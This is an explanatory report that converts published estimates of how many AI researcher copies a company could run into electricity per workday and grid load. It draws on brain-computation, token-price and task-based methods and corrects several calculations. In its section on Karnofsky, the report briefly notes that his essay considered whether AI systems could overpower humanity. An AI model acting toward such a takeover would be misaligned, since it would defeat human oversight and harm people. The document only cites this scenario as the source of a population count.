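# How much electricity a large population of AI researchers would need

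## What counts as an AI researcher, and how its electricity is measured

An AI researcher here is an AI system that does the work of the people who build AI systems. It proposes a change to a model or its training, writes the code, runs the tests and interprets the results. A company with one such system could copy it until it ran out of chips or the electricity to run them. Several people have estimated how many copies a company could run. When converted into electricity, their estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, and a good part of that gap comes from how each defines one researcher.

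The way AI is used in research today offers no natural unit for counting AI researchers. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Claude also increasingly runs experiments at Anthropic, while engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. In the quarter to September, the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 average. Volume of code is a poor measure of research, so this does not show that each engineer now has the output of 45. An agent that runs for ten minutes between two human decisions is also hard to call a researcher.

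Counting output avoids some of this trouble. From here on, our unit is the *human workday of output*, which is what a skilled person produces in eight hours, and we ask how many kilowatt-hours an AI system uses to produce one. An *agent-workday* is eight hours of an agent's running time, which can yield more or less than a human workday of output. An agent that finishes in one hour what takes a person eight has produced a full human workday of output in an eighth of an agent-workday, while an agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt has produced nothing. Few of the published estimates are in units of electricity, so we did most of the conversions ourselves and label them as ours.

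### From kilowatt-hours to megawatts

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total amount it uses over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A machine that draws 1 kilowatt for eight hours uses 8 kWh. A piece of work takes energy, while the maximum power of a grid connection or power station limits how many workers a site can run at once.

AI systems of the kind in question are language models. Running a trained model to produce output goes by the name of *inference*, to set it apart from training, and one running instance that works on its own thread of tasks is a *copy*. Models read and write text in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word. The electricity behind a workday is therefore a product of two numbers:

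**kWh per workday = tokens per workday × energy per token**

If each workday of output uses 1 kWh, a population producing a million workdays of output every day uses a million kilowatt-hours a day. Averaged over 24 hours, that is 41,667 kilowatts, or about 42 megawatts (MW), by our arithmetic. Power scales linearly with the energy per workday, so the same output would take about 4 MW at 0.1 kWh per workday and about 4.2 gigawatts (GW) at 100 kWh.

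That conversion assumes that the computers run evenly day and night. Doing the same work in eight hours would take 125 MW during those hours and nothing for the rest of the day. The conversion also counts a million workdays on every day of the week, which is as many as 1.4 million people would work on a five-day week. Both calculations are ours.

### Energy per token

The chips that run these models multiply and add numbers in enormous quantities. One such operation is a *FLOP*, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because many kinds of chip are in service, forecasters express a fleet's size as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Its *Methodology* calculates the number of *H100-equivalents* (H100e) by dividing a fleet's peak speed in 8-bit numbers by the H100's own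 peak, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, an H100's peak is about half that, or 10¹⁵.

No workload reaches a chip's peak performance. The share it does reach is called its *utilisation*, which is low for inference. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, explains that a model produces tokens one after another, and for each one the chip must load the model's weights from memory, along with a growing store of intermediate results from the text so far. The processors spend much of their time waiting for that data, so the speed of memory (its *bandwidth*) limits how fast the model produces tokens. Reading a long input is not limited in the same way. For training, Dean assumes a utilisation of 20% to 40%, depending on the kind of run. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for inference, so any electricity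 estimate based on that range also varies sixfold.

The H100e is a slightly awkward unit for estimating how many AI researchers a fleet can run, because two fleets with the same number of H100e can produce quite different numbers of tokens if one has faster memory. When Dean works out how many AI researchers a company could run, he uses the H100's memory bandwidth as a separate unit. He expects a specialised inference chip in 2027 to have the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200.

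The processors, memory and cabling in the same server as a chip also draw power, as do the switches between servers. Cooling and conversion losses add more. *All-in power* is the total, including the chips. Epoch AI calculates it in three steps for a data centre running at full load with Nvidia's GB200 systems. The servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their chips, all the computing equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. The data centre therefore draws 2.44 watts for each watt that reaches a chip.

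The last of those factors varies the most. It is a version of *power usage effectiveness*, the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computers. Epoch AI uses 1.2 as the default for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everybody else. Epoch AI's *Estimation* instead uses a single multiplier of 1.82 for the rest of the computing equipment and an average effectiveness of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023, compared with 1.43 for American data centres in general. Multiplying 1.82 by each of these averages gives an all-in multiplier between 2.1 and 2.6 (our arithmetic). The overhead is therefore known to within about a quarter, provided one checks whether a quoted gigawatt refers to the computers or to the whole site.

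Dean puts the all-in power per H100e at 1.3 kW for 2023, 1.0 kW for 2024, 0.75 kW for 2025, 0.70 kW for 2026 and 0.55 kW for 2027. The figures for 2025 onwards were projections when he published them in April 2025. They fall even though each new chip draws more power than the last, because computing speed rises faster than power draw. In his hardware table, an H100 takes 1,000 watts at the data-centre level, while the B200 that followed it takes 1,700 watts and is 2.5 times as fast, or 0.68 kW per H100e (our arithmetic). His yearly totals only add up if each figure applies to the chips made in that year. Because older chips stay in service, his average for the whole fleet at the end of 2027 is higher, at about 0.62 kW, or 62 GW for 100 million H100e (our arithmetic).

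Dean's figures look low next to Epoch AI's multipliers. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, and multiplying that by Epoch's 2.1 to 2.6 gives roughly 1.5 to 1.8 kW all-in (our arithmetic), well above Dean's 1.0 kW. Chips seldom draw their rated maximum, which may account for some of the difference. Actual electricity use could still be 50% higher than Dean's numbers imply, or somewhat more.

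For example, in round numbers, an H100e that draws 1 kW all-in and runs at 10% utilisation performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. We assume the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of late 2025. The chip then produces 1,000 tokens a second at one joule each, so a million tokens take 0.28 kWh (our arithmetic). At 5% utilisation and the same power, they take 0.56 kWh.

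A cluster draws somewhat less power when it is less busy, because an idle processor draws less than a busy one. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European policy think tank interface, puts typical utilisation in clusters with many clients at 30% to 40%, but cooling, networking and power conversion there use energy whether or not the servers are busy. Electricity per token therefore depends on both the machines and how full the operator keeps them.

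### Three meanings of "human-equivalent"

The large disagreements start with the other half of the formula, tokens per workday. Estimates of how many "human-equivalent" workers a company could run are based on one of three comparisons.

The oldest method compares computation. It divides a company's computing capacity by that of a human brain, commonly estimated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, to get a number of brains without counting tokens. However, an AI model may be more or less efficient than a brain, and Epoch AI notes that the brain's computing capacity is hard to estimate.

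A second comparison uses the speed of human thought, which is faster than speech or writing. Epoch AI assumes 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour workday. Dean assumes 10 words a second, or 600 a minute, which would come to about 380,000 tokens a workday (our arithmetic). Both estimates assume that a model's token is worth as much as a token of human thought, and nobody knows whether it is. Epoch AI itself gives translation as a counterexample, because GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

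The third estimate is based on completed tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has collected software tasks and recorded how long skilled people need for each. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which by our calculation is 3 to 33 times the estimate based on thinking speed.

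Applying all three to the same output makes the spread visible. Let the model of the worked example produce a trillion tokens a day:

| Meaning of "human-equivalent" | What one workday takes | Workers from a trillion tokens a day (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the brain's computation for eight hours | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 7,000 |
| Matches a person's thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | about 4.2 million |
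| Does tasks that take a person eight hours | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 125,000 to 1.25 million |

The top two rows differ by a factor of 600, even though the chips, the model and the electricity use are the same. Epoch AI's estimates of how many workers OpenAI could run also depended on the method. Brain computation gave about 100,000, and a blend of the other two methods gave a median of 7 million. The brain row here counts eight hours of brain computation a day, whereas Epoch AI's 100,000 assumes a brain that runs around the clock, and that difference alone changes the count by a factor of three.

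Task time comes closest to a human workday of output because it starts from work a person would otherwise have had to do. But the tasks are software tasks with clear goals, so they cover only part of a researcher's day and leave out deciding what is worth testing. They are also tasks the model can do. Where it fails, no number of tokens produces a workday of output, and a kilowatt-hour figure doesn't show how often that happens. Epoch AI says that its digital workers could not replace the same number of employees.

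### Two yardsticks

According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, an adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, a steady draw of about 20 watts. Over eight hours that comes to 0.16 kWh (our arithmetic). Hard thinking hardly changes the figure, because according to *The restless brain* the extra energy that goes with changes in brain activity is often less than 5% of the resting level. A million human brains working eight hours a day would average about 7 MW over the full day. The brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy, so counting the whole body would raise 0.16 kWh to about 0.8 kWh (our arithmetic in both cases). An AI system that used 1 kWh per workday would use about six times as much as the brain alone and slightly more than the whole body.

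The other yardstick is the size of the workforce that AI researchers would join. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the frontier laboratories, the handful of companies that train the most capable models, had on the order of 10,000 employees in total, only some of them researchers. The companies have grown since. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Together, those two headcounts are about equal to Epoch AI's total for all the frontier laboratories.

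Much of the hiring is for work other than research, though. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's, and it cautions that many OpenAI employees are in support roles. Ten thousand is probably still the right order of magnitude for the number of people who do the research, and may be too high. If matching one person's workday took 1 kWh, matching the output of all ten thousand would take about 0.4 MW. A million AI researchers would be a hundred times as many (our arithmetic).

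Kilowatt-hours per workday, as defined here, cover only the inference that runs the researchers. They exclude the researchers' experiments, which train and test models on separate chips. Dean expects a leading company in late 2027 to use 6% of its computing to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. The two loads need separate counts because the electricity for running researchers grows with the number of workdays, while the electricity for experiments depends on how much computing each workday's ideas require.

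## Early estimates from brain computation and training clusters, 2020 to 2024

The first estimates of how many AI workers one company could run came from attempts to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wanted such a forecast to guide its grants. One of its researchers estimated how much computation would match a human brain, and another used that figure to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level model. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives a number of workers, although neither report was written to produce one.

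### The brain figure

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he takes most seriously estimates how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the brain's signalling closely enough to perform the same tasks. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, and each carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. A computer that needs one operation per signal would need the same number of FLOP/s, and if it needs a hundred, the top of the range rises to about 10¹⁷ (our arithmetic). Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

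Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at body temperature (our arithmetic). Carlsmith puts the chance at under 10% that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain. He gives less weight to a third method, which scales up from the retina and the visual cortex, and did not vet estimates based on communication inside the brain.

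Carlsmith estimated how much computation would probably be enough given the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. A model could need far less, since a machine need not work the way a brain does, so electricity figures based on his estimate could be too high. He also warns that his numbers are back-of-the-envelope and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

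Carlsmith's colleague built the brain figure into a forecast of *transformative AI*, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that such a model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed thinking, ten times her central figure for the brain. The extra factor of ten allows for the state of model design in 2020. Her formula for the cost of training, slightly simplified, is:

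**Training FLOP = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds of experience in training**

The second term grows with the size of the model and the length of experience it needs before it can learn whether it did well. Cotra's median estimate of training compute ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on that length.

The formula explains why the estimated populations are so large. Dividing the training computation by the computation needed for one second of thinking gives the amount of experience the model went through in training. This can be millions of years, because models learn far more slowly than people do. After training, the same chips can run copies of the model for that many years in total.

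Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, estimated how many copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, could run on the cluster that trained it. In *Counting AGIs*, an attempt to estimate how many human-level AI systems could exist at first, cash and Taylor (2024) describe his calculation. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies a cluster speed of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He also assumed that the model had 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and used two operations per parameter for each token. The cluster could then produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

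The same result follows from the training data. On Davidson's assumptions, GPT-4 learned from about 10 trillion tokens. A person reading 10 tokens a second would need about 32,000 years to get through them. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, because training also runs backwards through the network to adjust it. The cluster that trained GPT-4 in 115 days could therefore produce about 30 trillion tokens in another 115 days, or 95,000 years of output at 10 tokens a second (our arithmetic).

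Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, applied the argument to a future human-level model. He was considering whether AI systems could overpower humanity, and needed to show that even systems no cleverer than people could match them in number. He assumed that the model would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run, so the training computation would be enough for 10¹⁶ seconds, or "about 300 million years' worth", of running time. Whoever built the model could therefore use the same amount of computation to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each", which is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google.

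The 10¹⁴ FLOP/s figure is a tenth of Cotra's estimate for the brain, but a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s she assumed a transformative model would need to run. The footnote with these inputs describes it as about a tenth of her central estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy, the same 10³⁰ FLOP would support only 3.2 million copies for a year (our arithmetic). Karnofsky says Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his, because they also require more computation for training. This is true for most of her range, but at the bottom, 10³¹ FLOP of training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy give 32 million copies, a tenth of his number.

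### The brain estimates in kilowatt-hours

Neither Carlsmith nor Karnofsky calculated electricity use, so the conversions here are ours. We use the chip from the earlier worked example, an H100e that draws 1 kW all-in and runs at 10% utilisation. It performs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per kilowatt-hour. A worker that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s uses half a chip and draws 500 watts, so an eight-hour workday takes 4 kWh. A million such workdays every day would need an average of 167 MW.

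| Computation per worker | Where the figure comes from | kWh per workday | Load of a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 0.4 | 17 MW |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Karnofsky | 4 | 167 MW |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Carlsmith's central figure | 40 | 1.7 GW |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Cotra's transformative model | 400 | 17 GW |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | High end of Carlsmith's range | 4,000 | 167 GW |

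At Carlsmith's central estimate, an AI worker would use 250 times as much electricity as the brain it is supposed to match. A million workers would need 17 MW at the low end of his range and more than a third of average US electricity use at the high end. Uncertainty about the chips is small by comparison. Raising utilisation to 30% would divide every row of the table by three, and using the 0.55 kW per H100e that Dean expects of chips made in 2027 would cut the figures by almost half.

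Karnofsky's whole population of about 317 million copies, at 500 watts each, would draw nearly 160 GW for a year, around a third of average American electricity consumption. He set the scenario around 2036, and chips ten times as efficient would reduce the draw to 16 GW. But estimating the number of copies from training computation assumes that there was enough power for the training. Cash and Taylor extended Epoch AI's projections of the largest feasible training runs and projected that these runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2034, with electricity as the limiting factor from 2030.

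### A hundred million researchers from the price of tokens

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness*, part *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, that AI systems could do the work of the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. He estimated that a leading company could then run "perhaps 100 million human-researcher-equivalents, running day and night". His calculation is in a footnote and does not refer to the brain.

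Aschenbrenner's estimate starts with a fleet of "10s of millions" of A100-equivalents (the A100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H100), each costing about $1 an hour. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's model at the time, cost about $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. Aschenbrenner takes this as one chip's hourly output, a little over 9 tokens a second, which gives about a trillion tokens an hour for the fleet. He assumes that people think at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the fleet's output equals that of "~200 million human-equivalents". He reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

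We get somewhat lower numbers when we redo the arithmetic. A trillion tokens an hour requires 30 million chips, so "10s of millions" must mean 30 million. A trillion divided by 6,000 is 167 million, and half of that is 83 million researchers. With 10 million chips, there would be 28 million.

A workday at 100 tokens a minute is 48,000 tokens, or 1.44 hours on one A100. An A100 does 16-bit arithmetic at about a third of an H100's speed, so at 1 kW per H100 we count a third of a kilowatt per A100-equivalent. A workday then takes 0.48 kWh, and a million workers need 20 MW. Real A100s would use more, because Nvidia rates them at up to 400 watts. With Epoch AI's overheads, each would draw 0.84 to 1.04 kW in total, so a workday would take 1.2 to 1.5 kWh and a million workers would need 50 to 62 MW.

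A full fleet of 30 million A100-equivalents would draw about 10 GW on our assumptions, half of it to run researchers. Each copy would use 60 watts, three times as much as a brain, while Karnofsky's copies use 500 watts. The populations in the two essays are similar in size, but Karnofsky's would need about 16 times as much power.

Two of the inputs to Aschenbrenner's calculation look wrong by a wide margin, in opposite directions. One is the number of tokens each chip produces. He treats the price of a token as the cost of the chips that produce it, so if OpenAI charged more than the chips cost, each chip produced more tokens than he counted. Cash and Taylor use an estimate of about 256 tokens a second for GPT-4 on one H100, which accounts for memory limits. At Aschenbrenner's rate, three A100s would produce only 28 tokens a second. At 1 kW, a million tokens take about 1.1 kWh at 256 tokens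 a second, compared with 10 kWh at his rate.

The assumed rate of human thought errs in the other direction. A hundred tokens a minute is about 75 words, which is slower than most people talk. Aschenbrenner calls it a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. Epoch AI's rate of 380 words a minute would give a workday five times as many tokens, and GPT-5's token use on real software tasks would give it 17 to 167 times as many. The next table combines these token counts with both rates of output (our arithmetic).

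| What counts as a workday | Tokens | kWh at Aschenbrenner's rate | kWh at 256 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's thinking speed | 48,000 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed | 240,000 | 2.4 | 0.26 |
| Software tasks that take a person eight hours | 0.8 to 8 million | 8 to 80 | 0.9 to 9 |

The values in the table differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Aschenbrenner's 0.48 kWh is near the middle, but mostly because the effects of assuming a slow chip and a slow thinking speed partly cancel out.

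He also has to assume that the price per token will stay about the same as models improve. Under the scaling laws he uses, a model's size, and so the cost of running it, grows with the square root of its training computation. He expects better algorithms to offset this increase. His evidence is that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than the much weaker GPT-3 had at its release, and that a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. This is reasonable evidence about the cost of a token, but not about how many tokens a researcher's workday will take.

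### Memory, utilisation and experiments

Memory speed holds back inference more than training, but dividing training FLOP by running FLOP assumes that chips work equally well at both. If chips reach 30% utilisation in training but only 10% when running copies, Karnofsky's 317 million copies become about 100 million. Carlsmith made a related simplification. His figures assume enough memory and bandwidth to keep every processor busy, though he acknowledges that FLOP/s are often not the real bottleneck. He gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store a simulated brain's connections and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

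Memory limits a large population less than a small one, because copies running on the same chips can share one set of parameters. Cotra's transformative model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which would fill the memory of 3,750 H100s at one byte each. Those chips could run about 75 copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (our arithmetic), so a company running millions of copies would need far more chips anyway. However, each copy also needs its own memory for intermediate results, which none of the estimates above counts.

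Running copies faster also takes more electricity for the same work. *Situational Awareness* suggests that a company could swap its many copies for about a million that work at 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner uses a rule from Jacob Steinhardt, which replaces k³ copies with a single copy that is k² times as fast. Total output therefore falls by a factor of k, and if the chips draw the same power, the electricity per workday rises by a factor of k. For Aschenbrenner's k of 5, that means 2.4 kWh instead of 0.48. His round numbers don't reflect this loss, since a million copies at 100 times human speed still come to 100 million human-equivalents. If the rule is applied strictly to copies that already run at five times human speed, about 160,000 remain, each running at 125 times human speed (our arithmetic).

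Karnofsky leaves out experiments, which makes sense for an essay about AI systems in general. Aschenbrenner reserves half his fleet for them, so including them would double his electricity per workday to about 1 kWh. He considers the shortage of chips for experiments the most important bottleneck, and expects a million-fold increase in research effort to make progress about ten times faster.

### Criticism since

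The longest response to these counts, by cash and Taylor, mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the method. For the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible in 2030, the brain figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 22 million human-equivalents, while Aschenbrenner's assumption of flat token costs gives 6.1 billion. They conclude that the first population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions.

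Their main objection is that a model's token may not be worth as much as a person's. If a model needs a thousand tokens where a person needs one, the population would be a thousandth as large, and each workday would use a thousand times the electricity. They point out that OpenAI's o1 already uses more tokens per answer because it writes out long chains of reasoning first. Using more computation on each answer could bring human-level AI sooner but also make it more expensive to run. Aschenbrenner recognized that models would use more tokens but thought his figure of 100 tokens a minute already accounted for this. GPT-5's record on software tasks suggests that it did not.

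In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics of the brain comparison point out, but defends the method as a way to set limits on a forecast. Such limits are useful for forecasting dates, because a tenfold error in computation may move the date by only a few years. They are less useful for estimating electricity, because a tenfold error in computation is a tenfold error in power.

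We can partly check these estimates against models that already do some of the work. At the 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token we assumed for GPT-5, eight hours' worth of software tasks comes to between 6 × 10¹² and 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s (our arithmetic). This is around the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and it fits with Epoch AI's finding that the brain comparison gives far fewer workers than Epoch's own method. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is closer to this result than the central figure he reduced. But GPT-5 could not do a researcher's whole job, and a model that could might need more computation per token, or many more tokens.

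## Epoch AI's count of the workers OpenAI could run, October 2025

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many workers OpenAI could run with the chips and the model it already had. Aschenbrenner's estimate and the brain estimates were for a model that nobody had built. Their median answer is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They call it a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. They first estimate how many tokens the chips could produce, and then how many workers those tokens amount to.

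### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI starts from reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, and estimates that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of them, or roughly 480,000 H100e, ran models for users (inference), and the rest did training and experiments.

At peak 8-bit speed, those chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day (our arithmetic). Epoch AI puts the real figure at about 10²⁵, which implies utilisation of around 12%. Its range for utilisation is 5% to 30%, based partly on estimates for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI also assumes that newer chips such as the GB200 calculate with 4-bit numbers, which they process faster.

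Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 300 billion of GPT-5's parameters are active for any one token. At two operations per active parameter, a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP by those two figures gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI rounds to between 10 and 100 trillion.

Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens per day from usage. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, they would send about 4 billion a day by September. If each message takes 4,000 tokens, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Developers who pay for direct access to the models add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gives a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI thinks this is roughly right because Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day.

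The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The chip method allows a tenfold range, so many usage figures would have fitted inside it, and the usage method assumes 4,000 tokens per message. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. At 800 tokens per message, the usage method would give 4 trillion tokens a day instead of 20 trillion (our arithmetic). The same article says a later total from Google very likely includes input. If Google's 35 trillion does too, the article's ratio of eight input tokens to one output token would reduce it to about 4 trillion output tokens. ChatGPT conversations may be longer than OpenRouter's requests, so 4 trillion isn't a better estimate than 19 trillion. But if it were right, there would be about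 a fifth as many workers, and each would need almost five times as much electricity.

Counting chat messages would also work less well today. According to vLLM (2026), a software project for running models, OpenAI reported that as of June 2026 its coding agent Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT.

### From tokens to people

Epoch AI assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in a workday. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the thinking of 80 million people. Epoch AI doesn't accept this number as it stands, because a model's token may not accomplish as much as a token of human thought.

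Its other conversion, from METR's software tasks at 0.8 to 8 million tokens a workday, gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two conversions into a median estimate of 7 million workers. This is close to the geometric midpoint of the METR range, 7.6 million (our arithmetic), so thinking speed seems to have had little effect on the median. The estimate implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per workday, eleven times the figure from the thinking-speed conversion.

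The estimate reaches either end of the interval only if several inputs push it in the same direction. By our arithmetic, 300 million workers at 240,000 tokens each would need 72 trillion tokens a day, in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, and 400,000 workers at 8 million tokens each would need 3.2 trillion, below the range from the chip method.

### The electricity for seven million workers

Epoch AI does not estimate electricity use, so the conversions here are ours. At 1 kW all-in per H100e, the 480,000 chips draw 480 MW, or 11.5 million kWh a day. Dividing that by the number of workers gives the electricity per workday.

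| Basis of the count | Workers | kWh per workday | Load of a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the interval | 300 million | 0.04 | 1.6 MW |
| Thinking speed | 80 million | 0.14 | 6 MW |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 24 million | 0.48 | 20 MW |
| **Combined median** | **7 million** | **1.6** | **about 70 MW** |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 2.4 million | 4.8 | 200 MW |
| Bottom of the interval | 400,000 | 29 | 1.2 GW |

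At the median, a worker's electricity use is about ten times the energy a human brain uses in eight hours and twice what the whole body uses. The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom.

The actual number of chips OpenAI had hardly affects the electricity per workday, because a fleet twice as large would run twice as many workers on twice the power. A twofold error in utilisation, operations per token or tokens per workday would change the result by a factor of two, because each changes how much work the same chips do.

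The 1 kW figure is approximate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports over 15 million H100e worldwide and a power requirement of over 10 GW, or about 0.7 kW each. Applying Epoch AI's overhead multipliers to Nvidia's rating for the H100 gave up to 1.8 kW. Over that range, the median workday would take between 1.1 and 3 kWh, a small uncertainty compared with the one about tokens.

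The count also assumes that all 480,000 chips do this work. In practice, they were serving ChatGPT users and developers, whose tokens Epoch AI counted. To run 7 million workers, OpenAI would have had to stop serving these customers.

### A ratio of 500 that should be nearer 60

Epoch AI compares its estimate of 7 million workers with the result of an older method, which divides the available computation by the brain's computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000.

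A ratio of 500 would fit a count of about 58 million workers. Denain and colleagues also write in the post's introduction that OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions of digital workers", which doesn't fit a median of 7 million either. They may have lowered the median late without updating either phrase, but that is a guess. With 58 million workers, each would use 0.2 kWh per workday instead of 1.6 kWh.

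Even a ratio of 60 exaggerates the gap, because the 116,000 brains run around the clock. They complete about 350,000 eight-hour workdays each day, which lowers the ratio to 20. The brain method implies 33 kWh of electricity per workday, compared with 1.6 kWh for Epoch AI's median.

### What the seven million could do

The most important limit, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that the 7 million count as workers only on tasks that AI systems could already do in October 2025. An AI researcher might therefore do a day of debugging on 1.6 kWh, but we can't use that figure to estimate the electricity needed for a day of choosing and interpreting experiments. Epoch AI expects the count to become more meaningful as the models take on more tasks.

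Failed attempts raise the figure too. If each attempt uses the same amount of electricity, an agent that succeeds half the time uses twice as much for each finished piece of work, or about 3.3 kWh per workday at the median. This excludes the electricity needed to check which attempts succeeded.

Epoch AI also says that its count leaves out how fast the systems run. Speed doesn't change the number of tokens, but it determines how many copies are needed to produce them. At 100 tokens a second, a copy produces 2.7 million tokens in about seven and a half hours, so it does about one human workday of work in one workday. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI uses elsewhere as the slowest speed users will accept, the same work takes more than 21 hours (our arithmetic). Matching the output of 7 million workers would then take about 6 million copies running day and night.

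Memory speed is a further limit, and it matters more as the text a model is working from grows. Epoch AI notes that this would show up in its calculation as lower utilisation, and that one could model a company's memory bandwidth directly, as Dean does. Research agents work from long histories, so this limit probably raises their electricity use above the median.

### Other counts by the same route

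Two shorter calculations also convert chips into workers using tokens or token prices. Both give slightly higher electricity figures than Epoch AI's median.

In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed equates half an hour on an H100 with an hour of expert labour, on tasks that models can already do. He bases this on prices. In METR's study, a model did roughly 13 hours of human work for about $80, or about $6 an hour, which is half of what Amazon's cloud service charged for an hour on an H100. An eight-hour workday therefore takes four H100-hours, or 4 kWh at 1 kW per H100, so a million workers need an average of 167 MW (our arithmetic).

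Each of Epoch AI's 7 million workers needs 0.2 H100-hours per hour of labour, so the two counts differ by a factor of 2.4. The counts aren't independent evidence, because both rely on METR's tasks.

The electricity estimate depends heavily on the price of an H100-hour. Aschenbrenner's $1 an hour for an A100 corresponds to about $3 for an H100. At that rate, $6 buys two hours instead of half an hour, so a workday takes 16 kWh instead of 4. Accounting for the seller's profit lowers the estimate. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its models, which would leave only $3 of the $6 for computing and reduce the 4 kWh to 2.

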